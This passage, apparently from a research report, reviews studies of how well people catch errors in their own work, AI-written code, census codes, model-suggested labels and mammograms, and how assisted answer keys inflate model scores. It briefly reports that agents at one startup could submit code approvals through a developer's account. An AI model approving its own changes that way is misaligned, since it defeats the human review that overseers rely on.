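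Trouche and colleagues think people examine an argument less carefully whenever they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. People nearly always agree with their own conclusions, so they are nearly always lenient with their own arguments. If so, a colleague who already believes that arrears are rising may not be much help in checking the reasoning in the housing report. A colleague who doubts it would probably check more carefully, but the false alarms in these experiments suggest that they would also reject some sound arguments.

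### Which kinds of error authorship affects

For misspellings and wrong words, the kind of error matters more than who wrote the text. In Burgoyne's second experiment, students found 88.2% of misspellings but 83.2% of wrong words. They found 91.1% of errors in nouns, verbs and similar words, compared with 82.0% in grammatical words such as "and" or "of". The grammatical words were shorter on average, which may partly explain the second gap. Both gaps are several times the one-point difference between writers and strangers in Burgoyne's pooled results.

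*What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022) reviews research on which errors people miss, but doesn't focus on people checking their own text. Mouthaan and Vitello found that mix-ups between words that sound alike, such as "see" and "sea", are especially hard to catch, and that people tend to skim common words and guess predictable ones. They also warn that there are few proofreading studies. Someone who didn't write the text is prone to these lapses too, so having another person check it doesn't remove them.

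None of these experiments tested people on a draft they had asked an AI model to write. The analyst with the housing report didn't choose most of its words, so for surface errors the closest comparison is a student who has already read another person's essay. In the proofreading experiments, people in that position did at least as well as people new to the text, so there is little reason to think the analyst would miss more of these errors than a colleague would.

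Errors of reasoning are different, because the analyst may agree with the model's conclusion as readily as with their own. The experiments by Trouche and colleagues suggest that agreeing would make the analyst less critical, even of an argument the model wrote. If the analyst has misunderstood what the charity means by arrears, we can't tell from either set of experiments how likely they are to discover it, because the proofreading researchers removed writers' own mistakes, and Trouche and colleagues gave the right answer to everyone who had been wrong.

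## How well programmers check their own code, with and without AI

Programmers have better records of their errors than writers do, because faulty code often fails when someone runs it. Researchers were measuring how well people check programs and spreadsheets decades before AI models could write either. Someone who has an AI model write code still has to check it, but without having written it.

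### Reviews, inspections and spreadsheets before AI

Engineers who learn Humphrey's Personal Software Process (PSP) log every defect they find and the stage at which they find it. Hayes and Over (1997), in *The Personal Software Process*, analysed the logs of 298 engineers in training. By the end of training, the share of defects a typical engineer caught before compiling had risen by about 50 percentage points. These engineers were checking their own work, so the result supports Humphrey's claim that a slow, structured review catches errors programmers would otherwise leave for the compiler or the tests.

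However, a defect gets into the log only if the engineer eventually finds it, so the true detection rate is lower than the rate calculated from the log. The logs also contain errors. *Investigating Data Quality Problems in the PSP* (Disney and Johnson, 1998) found 1,539 mistakes in the records of 89 student projects.

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, developed a team method much like the code inspections that Myers and colleagues describe. Team members study the code separately before they go through it together. *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a program at the insurer Aetna in which inspections found 82% of the known errors. Like the PSP logs, this figure leaves out errors that nobody found. The programmer was also present at the inspections, so we can't tell how many of those errors colleagues found.

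In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko gave students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, so he knew how many there were to find. Students working alone found 63% of them, slightly more than the 57% that Littlewood and colleagues' students found when reading railway-signalling code. Groups of three found 83%. If three people each miss 37% of the errors independently, all three will miss only about 5%. Panko's groups missed 17%, so their members probably overlooked many of the same errors, although a group can also talk someone out of a correct finding.

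Of these studies, only Panko's compares two ways of checking the same material, with students working alone or in groups of three. None of the students had built the spreadsheet. The PSP engineers reviewed their own programs, while the Aetna team inspected a different program at a different stage, so comparing their figures can't show whether a team finds more than a careful author.

### Confidence in code that a model wrote

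In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) soon cast doubt on the security result. In that study, 58 students did a different programming task, and those with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at most 10% more often than those without. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, so we can't infer from either how secure a current model's code is. There are also signs that people have become more cautious about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that software projects take longer to review AI-written changes when they concern security,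 and accept fewer of them, though the longer reviews aren't necessarily better.

The finding about confidence has held up better. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Each task had a written brief, and participants could submit their code only after it passed an automatic check. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the check caught in another two, and had a silent defect, one that the check missed, in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

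Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. They may have been judging partly by the result, since finding a bug is a reason to feel thorough. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

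Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the automatic check. The trouble was that much of this checking couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the brief wouldn't necessarily show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got each time:

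| What happened with the defects that participants did not fix | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| They relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

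About two-thirds of the failures (29 of 43) happened because participants never tested anything specific to the task. The detection rate was 45% if we count the four defects they recognised but couldn't fix. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest task.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely delegated.

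After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first. More of their checks were relevant and they were better at recognising what the results meant, though they didn't check more often and their confidence hardly changed. This fits Humphrey's view that programmers improve once they see a record of their own errors, although practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

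A defect that set off the automatic check may have had a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a defect, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people.

Participants in this experiment produced the code by directing the agent. Nobody else reviewed the same code, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have found more than the 45% of defects that participants found. The experiment also had no group that wrote the programs by hand and then checked them. It does show that people who direct an agent can miss more than half of its silent defects and still feel sure of the result.

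### Who merges an agent's code

Outside the laboratory, a colleague may also look at the code. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, people propose a change to a project by opening a pull request. Someone with the right permissions can then merge it, making the change part of the project.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by coding agents with 6,618 by people. The same user submitted and merged 77.5% of the merged agent requests and 57.6% of the merged human ones. Programmers were merging their own work well before agents arrived. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021) found that whether the contributor was also the integrator, the person who merges the change, influenced the decision on a pull request more than any other factor. Core members of a project can merge their own requests, while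 outsiders usually have to persuade someone else to merge theirs.

A "user" here is a GitHub account. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them, whereas Copilot and Devin use their own accounts. The first three opened about 71% of the agent pull requests that Yoshioka and colleagues studied. For these, "same user" normally means that the person who launched the agent also merged its code. If a developer launches Copilot or Devin and then merges the result, the merge is recorded as involving two users, even though only one person took part. The 77.5% could therefore understate how often developers merge code from agents they launched themselves.

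Developers who merge their own requests may first have waited for a colleague's approval. In the same set of 33,596 agent requests, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the submitter's. Merges by software can also follow human review. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that a person had already completed a review in 33 (61%) of the merges by automated accounts. But approval from a second account doesn't prove that a second person looked at the code. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that agents at one startup could submit approvals through a developer's account.

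*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of pull requests from AI agents had no recorded review, and that 59% of the rest were reviewed only by AI. The projects that use agents most may rarely review any code, whether a person or an agent wrote it. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agent ones and 31% of the human ones.

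People's comments in those reviews differed more. About 26% of their comments on agent requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human requests. These comments can reflect real checking, since someone who tells an agent to fix an error has presumably noticed it. They may also come from the person who launched the agent.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, separated the submitter from everyone else. They looked at merged requests in 2,860 public projects and worked out, for the average project, which people had taken part in the review:

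| People who took part in the review | Agent requests | Human requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the submitter | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the submitter | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the submitter took part in reviewing about 25% of agent requests and 48% of human ones (the sum of the last two rows). Agarwal and colleagues point out that the comparison reverses if we treat the agent as the author, because a review by the developer who launched it then counts as a review by someone else. Counted this way, about 66% of agent requests had a reviewer other than their author.

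The better reading depends on what we want from the second reviewer. The developer may read the agent's code with fresh eyes, but will bring any misunderstanding of the task into the review. The lower figure applies to catching that kind of error, because the developer counts as the author.

Developers have become less likely to merge agent code that no person has reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human requests. Most of the change seems to have come from submitters reviewing their own requests, with a smaller increase in reviews by others. More reviews don't necessarily mean closer ones. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent code and found that as they gained experience, their approval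 rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left fewer comments on specific lines.

None of these studies counted the errors that reviewers missed. The closest measure is how often merged changes later needed a fix. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that 3.7% of merged agent requests needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent requests. Submitters may have reviewed the agents' code less well, or the code may have had more errors to begin with. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't compare requests that submitters merged themselves with requests that others merged.

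### What the maker knows that an outsider doesn't

Humphrey's best argument for having programmers check their own code was that they know what it is for. A programmer who has written a function by hand also knows why they chose their method and which parts gave them trouble. Someone who asks an agent for the same function still knows its purpose, but may not know why the agent used a particular method or which parts were hard to get right.

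Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that writing code used to guarantee some understanding of it, because a programmer who didn't understand a system couldn't get far changing it. With an agent, a programmer can have a change that passes every test and may not realise that they don't understand it. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said they knew what output to expect but not how all of the code worked, so they ran the tests and accepted it.

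Knowing the purpose of a piece of work seems to help people find errors in what an AI wrote. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) gave 13 practitioners at a large software company 30 minutes to produce a design document with an agent and review it. Nine of them identified or suspected at least one error. The other four lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review the document. One document incorrectly described a publish/subscribe connection, a way for programs to exchange messages. Another was about the wrong component, an error that is easier to spot for someone who knows what they asked for.

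These results don't give a detection rate, because Klatt and colleagues didn't say how many errors each document had, and a suspicion may be wrong. Because the four people lacked both knowledge and time, we can't tell which they needed more. People also didn't always deal with the problems they noticed. Nine of the 13 accepted the agent's document largely as it stood, including at least five who had identified or suspected an error. Several blamed the time limit or said they didn't know the feature well enough.

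The researchers excluded the person who had written the original document, because that person could have reconstructed it from memory. This was sensible, since they wanted to know what people could recover from the company's files, but it meant the study couldn't show how much an original author's knowledge helps.

Outsiders often have trouble working out what an agent's code is meant to do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that agent requests rejected for poor design often didn't explain the design. Reviewers then had to guess at the reasons and could reject a sound solution because they didn't see the point of it, a false alarm that the maker might have prevented. In the blog posts and forum discussions that Agarwal and colleagues collected, programmers also complained that they had to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code before they could review it. *Plausible Is Not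 Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most put more weight on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI than on the usual information about a change's author. They seem to want someone who can answer for the code, even if that person didn't write it.

Whether programmers can answer for code an agent wrote depends on what they did before the agent started. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described setting limits before they wrote a prompt and planning the work with the agent. A developer who has agreed on a plan can notice when the code departs from it. One practitioner in Klatt and colleagues' study had done no such preparation, and said they felt no ownership of the resulting document because they had "just clicked and asked the question." They knew little more about it than a colleague who had seen the same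 request would.

A maker can also know exactly what the code should do and still fail to check whether it does. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could reopen the brief at any time, but they failed to fix most of the silent defects. Those who found the refund error had to turn a sentence about refunds into a test with a known answer, or read the code closely enough to see what was missing. A colleague with the brief could have done either. So if the maker writes down what they want, a second reader can share much of the advantage that Humphrey claimed for the maker. The exception is anything the maker wants but didn't think to write down, so that is where the maker's own review of AI-written code is likely to be most useful.

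Programmers may also be more willing to fix code they wrote themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite studies from before coding agents in which developers fixed about half of their own defects and said they did so mainly because they felt responsible for their code. In one of these studies, an automated testing tool had found the defects, so the developers were good at repairing errors they hadn't found themselves. This agrees with Myers and colleagues, who trusted programmers to fix their own errors but not to find them.

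A programmer who misunderstands what the code is for will check it against the same misunderstanding. The programmer who sorted the client's list in the wrong order would ask an agent for the same order and approve the result, but a colleague who had spoken to the client could see the error from the output alone.

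## Whether checkers judge a machine's draft or adopt it

A colleague who checks an AI-assisted report may understand the client better than the person who produced it did, but both start from a finished draft. Statistical offices had this problem long before AI models could write. Census clerks make a vast number of small judgements that other clerks check, and Swedish statisticians found that the second clerk often let the first one's errors stand.

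### Clerks who could see the first answer

People describe their jobs on census forms in their own words, and clerks give each description a numeric code for an occupation or industry. In dependent verification, a second clerk checks the code and can see what the first clerk chose. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) reports that the Swedish statistics office often assumed that dependent verifiers leave half of the wrong codes unchanged. An office can instead use independent verification, where other clerks code the same form separately and a rule such as a majority vote decides which code to use.

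In 1967 the office tested this on forms from the 1965 census that verifiers had already checked. Three especially skilled coders coded a sample of the forms afresh, without seeing each other's answers. The researchers treated the majority answer as correct, and an expert decided whenever all three coders disagreed. The results for one of the four samples were:

| What the clerks coded | Wrong before the check | Wrong after the check | Reduction |
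| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relationship to the head of the household | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

The verifiers removed only about a third of the errors in the industry codes, even though they were checking another person's work and so could not have been biased by having produced it. They may have detected somewhat more than a third, because any errors they introduced by replacing right codes with wrong ones would offset some of their corrections.

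Lyberg also thinks the method probably made dependent verification look worse than it was. The three skilled coders agreed on only 86% of the industry codes. When they split two to one, a clerk who had chosen the same code as the dissenting coder was still counted as wrong.

Lyberg gives no detection rate for clerks who coded the same forms without seeing the first code. The closest comparison comes from separate tests on occupation coding, in which an expert judged the majority code from independent coders to be wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Nearly 10% of the Swedish industry codes were still wrong after dependent verification. The tests used different material and only one expert, so they support independent verification but don't show how much better it is. By 1986 Statistics Sweden had more or less switched to independent verification, despite the extra cost and time. One way to save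 money was to start with two coders and bring in a third only when they disagreed.

Independent coders can still make the same mistake. In Lyberg's example from coding causes of death, one instruction is to enter 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later one is to change this to 123 if the form also lists a second diagnosis. Two coders who stopped reading after the first instruction would outvote a colleague who had read both, and the colleague's correct code would be recorded as an error.

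Lyberg also argues that offices tend to have their best people check codes when they should be assigning them. Suppose one group of clerks gets 10% of codes wrong, another gets 20% wrong, and both catch half of the errors in the work they check. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, which was the usual arrangement, 10% of the codes end up wrong. If they swap, only 5% do. Managers resisted the swap. The argument assumes that skilled and unskilled checkers detect errors at about the same rate, which Lyberg says the Swedish evaluations roughly supported. If this were also true of AI drafts, an analyst who was better than the model at applying the charity's definition of arrears should write that part of the report, because reviewing the model's draft would leave more errors.

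Survey researchers have seen the same tendency in fieldwork. Before some door-to-door surveys, workers walk the streets and list every home. In dependent listing, they start from an existing list and correct it as they go. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* reports an experiment in which workers with a list tended not to add homes it had missed or delete entries that didn't belong. They could have checked the list against the buildings in front of them, so a lack of information can't explain all of the errors. A nurse who hears the dose a colleague calculated before working out their own is in much the same position.

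### Annotators who saw a model's labels

Annotation with AI now often works like dependent verification, with a model in place of the first clerk. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected 7,000 annotations from 350 online workers to see how a model's suggestions affect people's labels. None of the workers had prompted the model, so they were checking its work rather than their own.

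The researchers took 200 excerpts from recorded group conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and 200 from conversations in Boston before a mayoral election. For the New York excerpts, workers chose from 20 labels that community workers had drawn up, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, and could apply several labels to an excerpt or none. Five workers labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

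One group of workers saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of labels under each excerpt, suggested by GPT-4, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth group got an answer form with the suggested labels already highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues then repeated the plain-list test with another model, Llama 3.1, and again with the Boston excerpts.

Workers followed the suggestions closely. On the New York excerpts, majorities of workers who hadn't seen GPT-4's labels chose 40% of them. When workers could see the labels, majorities chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, so the note about AI can't have deterred many people. Majorities chose 65% of Llama's suggestions when they could see them. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

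Rushing doesn't explain this, since people spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. Those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the extra time. People with suggestions failed simple comprehension questions about as often as those without, and most assisted groups felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. A supervisor who looked at time spent and confidence would not have noticed a problem.

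These labels are a matter of judgement, so a shift towards the model's answers doesn't necessarily make them less accurate. GPT-4 may have identified themes that the workers would have overlooked. But the shift would change what a reader learns from the data. Without suggestions, majorities of workers found only four excerpts in which someone based their vaccine decision on data. When workers could see GPT-4's list, majorities found 19, which made this motive as common as wanting life to return to normal. A health department planning a campaign might reach a different conclusion about whether statistics persuade people depending on which labels it used, even though people had approved both sets.

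Experts also adopt a machine's draft. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. Two drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's suggestions and two worked without them. The assisted pair mostly merged or removed the model's topics and ended up with 12, while the unassisted pair agreed on 27. With so few people, some of that gap may come from individual differences. All four then settled on a final list of 20, which included five topics that the model had missed altogether, among them policing and surveillance.

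The specialists then assigned these topics to the paragraphs of four new interviews. For each interview, one specialist had the model's labels and another worked without them. Unassisted specialists agreed with 44.0% of the model's labels, and assisted specialists with 71.4%. With assistance, agreement rose from 31.4% to 84.9% on one interview and barely changed on another. The assisted specialists also worked more than twice as fast, at 225 words a minute compared with 96. Schroeder and colleagues found no such gain in speed, so people seem to adopt a model's labels whether or not doing so saves them time.

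The models in both studies are long out of date, and a newer one would presumably make fewer bad suggestions. Adopting its suggestions would then do less harm on average, but it wouldn't make people any better at noticing the bad ones that remained.

### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Developers often test a model by comparing its answers with an answer key that people have made. If those people saw the model's answers first, the model is partly marking its own work. Schroeder and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things: how many of the model's labels are in the key, and how many of the key's labels the model found. It is

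F1 = 2 × (labels in both) / (labels from the model + labels in the key)

GPT-4's labels scored an average of 0.47 and Llama's 0.44 against an answer key made by unassisted workers. The same labels scored 0.79 for both models against a key made by workers who had seen that model's suggestions.

To see where the increase comes from, suppose a model applies the label "mistrust" to 40 excerpts and unassisted people also apply it to 40, with 20 excerpts in common. The model's score is 2 × 20 / 80 = 0.5. Now suppose people see the model's labels before they decide. They accept the label on 12 of the 20 excerpts that only the model had labelled. They also follow the model in leaving it off 12 of the 20 that only they would have labelled. The key still has 40 labels, but 32 of them now match the model's, so the score rises to 2 × 32 / 80 = 0.8.

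When the model and the people use a label equally often, there is a simple rule. If the model's score starts at F, and people side with the model on a share *a* of the labels where they would have differed, the new score is

F + a(1 − F)

In the example, *a* is 0.6. Applying the same rule to the averages for GPT-4 also gives about 0.6, which would mean that workers deferred to the model in around three-fifths of their disagreements with it. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 and the workers did not use every label equally often. If people always deferred to the model, the score would be 1 however bad the model was.

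Under this rule, the score can also rise most where the model and the people had disagreed most. GPT-4's largest gain was on a label for health education and support, where its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. It gained nothing on discussion of life after the pandemic, where it already scored 0.81. There were limits to what people would accept, though, and the score on a label for reflections on the conversation itself rose only from 0.13 to 0.40.

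Switching to a different model for the suggestions might not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from unassisted people. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the workers. An answer key that people made with GPT-4's help would therefore probably inflate Llama's score as well, and would lower the score of any model that labeled the excerpts more as people do. To find out how good a model is, a developer needs at least a sample of labels from people who have not seen any model's answers.

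### What makes people reject a suggestion

Schroeder and colleagues had an unassisted group but no correct answers to compare its work with. Beck and colleagues used emissions figures that were clearly right or wrong, but they showed every participant a suggestion, so their experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made unaided. It is more useful for studying what makes people more or less willing to reject a suggestion.

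The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions by hand, which let them decide where the errors went. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then judged the same seven figures, four of which were wrong. The first three suggestions made no real difference to how people judged these seven, contrary to what Beck and colleagues had expected. Participants may have judged each table separately, or may have arrived with opinions of AI that three examples couldn't change. The result gives little reason to hope that a few obvious errors at the start will make a checker more careful.

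Having to type in corrections made participants miss more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click "incorrect", and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, but no worse at telling errors from correct output. Whether that is harmful depends on the job. A hospital would usually prefer false alarms to missed errors, while someone sorting holiday photographs might not.

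About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them also rejected more figures that were correct, but were still more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the people keenest on AI. Beck and colleagues point out that this larger group is what an organisation would get if it simply advertised for annotators. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that goes with scepticism may explain part of the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that telling people to distrust AI would make them better checkers.

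People don't accept everything a machine suggests. One of the correct suggestions looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can report emissions from electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Participants also caught few of the errors that broke a definition, and the Swedish verifiers did worse on the harder codes. When people can't easily work out the answer, they have little to judge the suggestion by except how plausible it looks.

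People would struggle with hard items even without a suggestion, so these results alone don't show that seeing a suggestion does harm. Shi and colleagues come closest to showing this, because they had both correct answers and unassisted groups, and assisted committees did much worse on the items that the model got wrong. They ran those groups as separate studies, but the effect is in the same direction as the one on labels in Schroeder and colleagues' randomised comparison. People often adopt a wrong answer that they would have avoided on their own.

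### Whether an AI-assisted draft feels like one's own

The annotators and policy specialists had no part in producing the suggestions they checked. The housing analyst prompted the model and edited its draft, so the report is partly the analyst's own work. How much it feels that way to the analyst depends on how much prompting and editing the analyst did.

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people produce four short stories each. Participants wrote one story themselves and prompted GPT-3.5 for the other three, with a different minimum prompt length each time. After each story, they rated how much it felt like theirs, how responsible they felt for it and how connected they felt to it. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

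| How people produced a story of 150 to 200 words | Average ownership score |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt with a minimum of 3 words | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Wrote the story without AI | 6.29 |

Even people who wrote a prompt as long as the story felt less ownership than when they wrote the story themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers required even longer prompts, and ownership levelled off. People who wrote longer prompts included more of the plot and got stories closer to what they had written. That may matter for checking, because a detailed prompt gives its writer a firmer idea of what the draft should say.

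Joshi and Vogel did not test whether people caught errors, and it isn't clear whether ownership would make people check more or less carefully. Myers and colleagues would expect it to make them reluctant to find fault, but the ownership score included feeling responsible, which could just as well make them check properly. People can also claim a text without feeling that it is theirs. In an earlier experiment that Joshi and Vogel describe, people signed postcards that an AI had written and felt no ownership of the words, yet did not name the AI as an author.

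After a while, people also lose track of which parts of the work were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. About a week later, they saw 40 of their own items mixed with 20 they had never worked on, and had to say whether each idea and each sentence had come from them alone or from working with AI.

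People identified the source of an idea most accurately when they had done everything themselves and least accurately when they had shared the work with AI. Compared with unaided work, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower if the idea came from AI and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower if the person had the idea and AI helped with the sentence. Most readers will take these as larger drops in accuracy than they are. If people were right 90% of the time about their unaided ideas (odds of nine to one), a 95% reduction in the odds would leave them right about 31% of the time, and an 86% reduction about 56%. People who used AI for both steps remembered better than these figures would suggest, presumably because they had less need to distinguish their own contributions from the AI's.

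People also overestimated how well they had done, particularly on the sources of ideas. Zindulka and colleagues warn that someone who mistakes AI text for their own may trust a document more than they should. The housing analyst, who could easily make this mistake, may plan to check the model's paragraphs against the data and only skim their own. That requires knowing which are which, and after a week the analyst may be confident but wrong. Waiting before the final check therefore has a drawback when a model helped write the draft, unless the analyst has kept a record of who wrote what.

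### An experiment that would separate authorship from the draft

The analyst might miss an error because they made the report, or because a plausible draft would mislead anyone. If authorship is the problem, people who prompt and edit more should miss more errors, and a stranger should do better with the same draft. If the draft is the problem, the amount of prompting shouldn't matter, and a stranger should do as badly as the person who asked for the draft.

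In the annotation experiments, people adopted suggestions they had no part in making, which fits the explanation based on the draft. But the experiments tested only such people, so authorship might still add further misses. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, only the people who directed the coding agent checked its code. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary both who prompted the model and who checked the result in the same experiment.

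Researchers could give prompters a brief, such as the one for the arrears report, along with the raw data behind it, and ask each of them to write the report with a model. They would randomly assign each prompter either to write a short prompt and leave the draft alone, or to write a detailed prompt and edit the result. Letting the prompters choose would bias the comparison, because people who choose to write detailed prompts are probably more careful in general.

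Next, the researchers would plant the same number of errors in every report, in sentences that the prompter had not changed. Longer prompts may well produce better drafts, so without planted errors the heavy prompters might miss fewer errors only because their drafts contained fewer. The planted errors should include some that a checker can identify from the data, such as a wrong total, and some that depend on a definition, such as reporting arrears per tenant instead of per household.

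The prompter and a stranger would then check identical copies of the report. Both would have the brief, the data and the same amount of time. A second stranger would have the same materials and time, but would use some of that time to work out the main figures before opening the report. The researchers would record false alarms as well as misses.

| Comparison | If authorship causes the misses | If the visible draft causes them |
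| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompter and stranger with the same draft | The stranger finds more errors | They find about the same number |
| Prompters who did a lot of prompting and editing, and prompters who did little | Those who did a lot find fewer | They find about the same number |
| Stranger who works out the figures first, and stranger who starts with the draft | They find about the same number | The one who works first finds more |

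Both causes could be at work, and the table would then show a mixture. A tie between the prompter and the stranger would be harder to interpret. Humphrey would expect prompters to gain from knowing what the report is for, and this could hide a similar loss from authorship. Giving the stranger the prompt as well as the brief would remove much of that advantage. The researchers could also borrow the method of Trouche and colleagues and tell some prompters that the draft came from someone else's prompt. People who had written only a few words would be the most likely to believe this. Their results would show whether thinking of a draft as one's own matters apart from knowing its contents.

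The experiment would have to be much larger than the early ones on proofreading. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between prompters and strangers, and about 250 in each group for a 5-point gap. Testing whether the gap is 10 points wider among heavy prompters than light ones would take about 125 people in each of four groups. Comparing people who read the same report would reduce these numbers somewhat, because some reports are harder to check than others.

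Planted errors would still not include those caused by the prompter misreading the brief. The researchers should compare each prompt with the brief to identify these errors and count them separately, because a stranger could catch more of them even if authorship had no effect on how closely the prompter read the report.

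## What a second reader adds in clinics

Breast-screening programmes have measured what a second checker adds in far more cases than any experiment on proofreading or code has. In double reading, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and each decides whether to recall her for more tests. The reading is blinded if the second specialist can't see the first's decision, which makes the second check independent. If they disagree, some programmes recall the woman. Others use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides.

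Double reading differs from checking the housing report because the first radiologist interprets the image but didn't make it, so nobody remembers what it was supposed to show. The second radiologist also reads the image itself, like a colleague who works out the arrears from the raw data without opening the report. Double reading can therefore show how much a second person adds by judging the same evidence, but not how well people check their own work.

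### The gain from a second radiologist

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. The programme had no arbitration, so it recalled every woman either radiologist flagged.

| | First radiologist alone | Both radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) |
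| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second radiologist found 82 cancers that the first had missed, an increase of 13%. Each of these came with about 6.5 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first radiologist found.

Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed another 162 cancers in women whom the programme had cleared. A supervisor found six more by re-examining scans that had worried the staff who took them. Counting these, the first radiologist missed 250 of 866 cancers (29%), and the second found only a third of those 250. An equally good radiologist whose misses were unrelated to the first one's would have found 71% of them. In the formula for two checkers, this corresponds to an r of about 0.54. The overlap is probably smaller for cancers that were visible at the screening, because some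 of the later ones may not have been.

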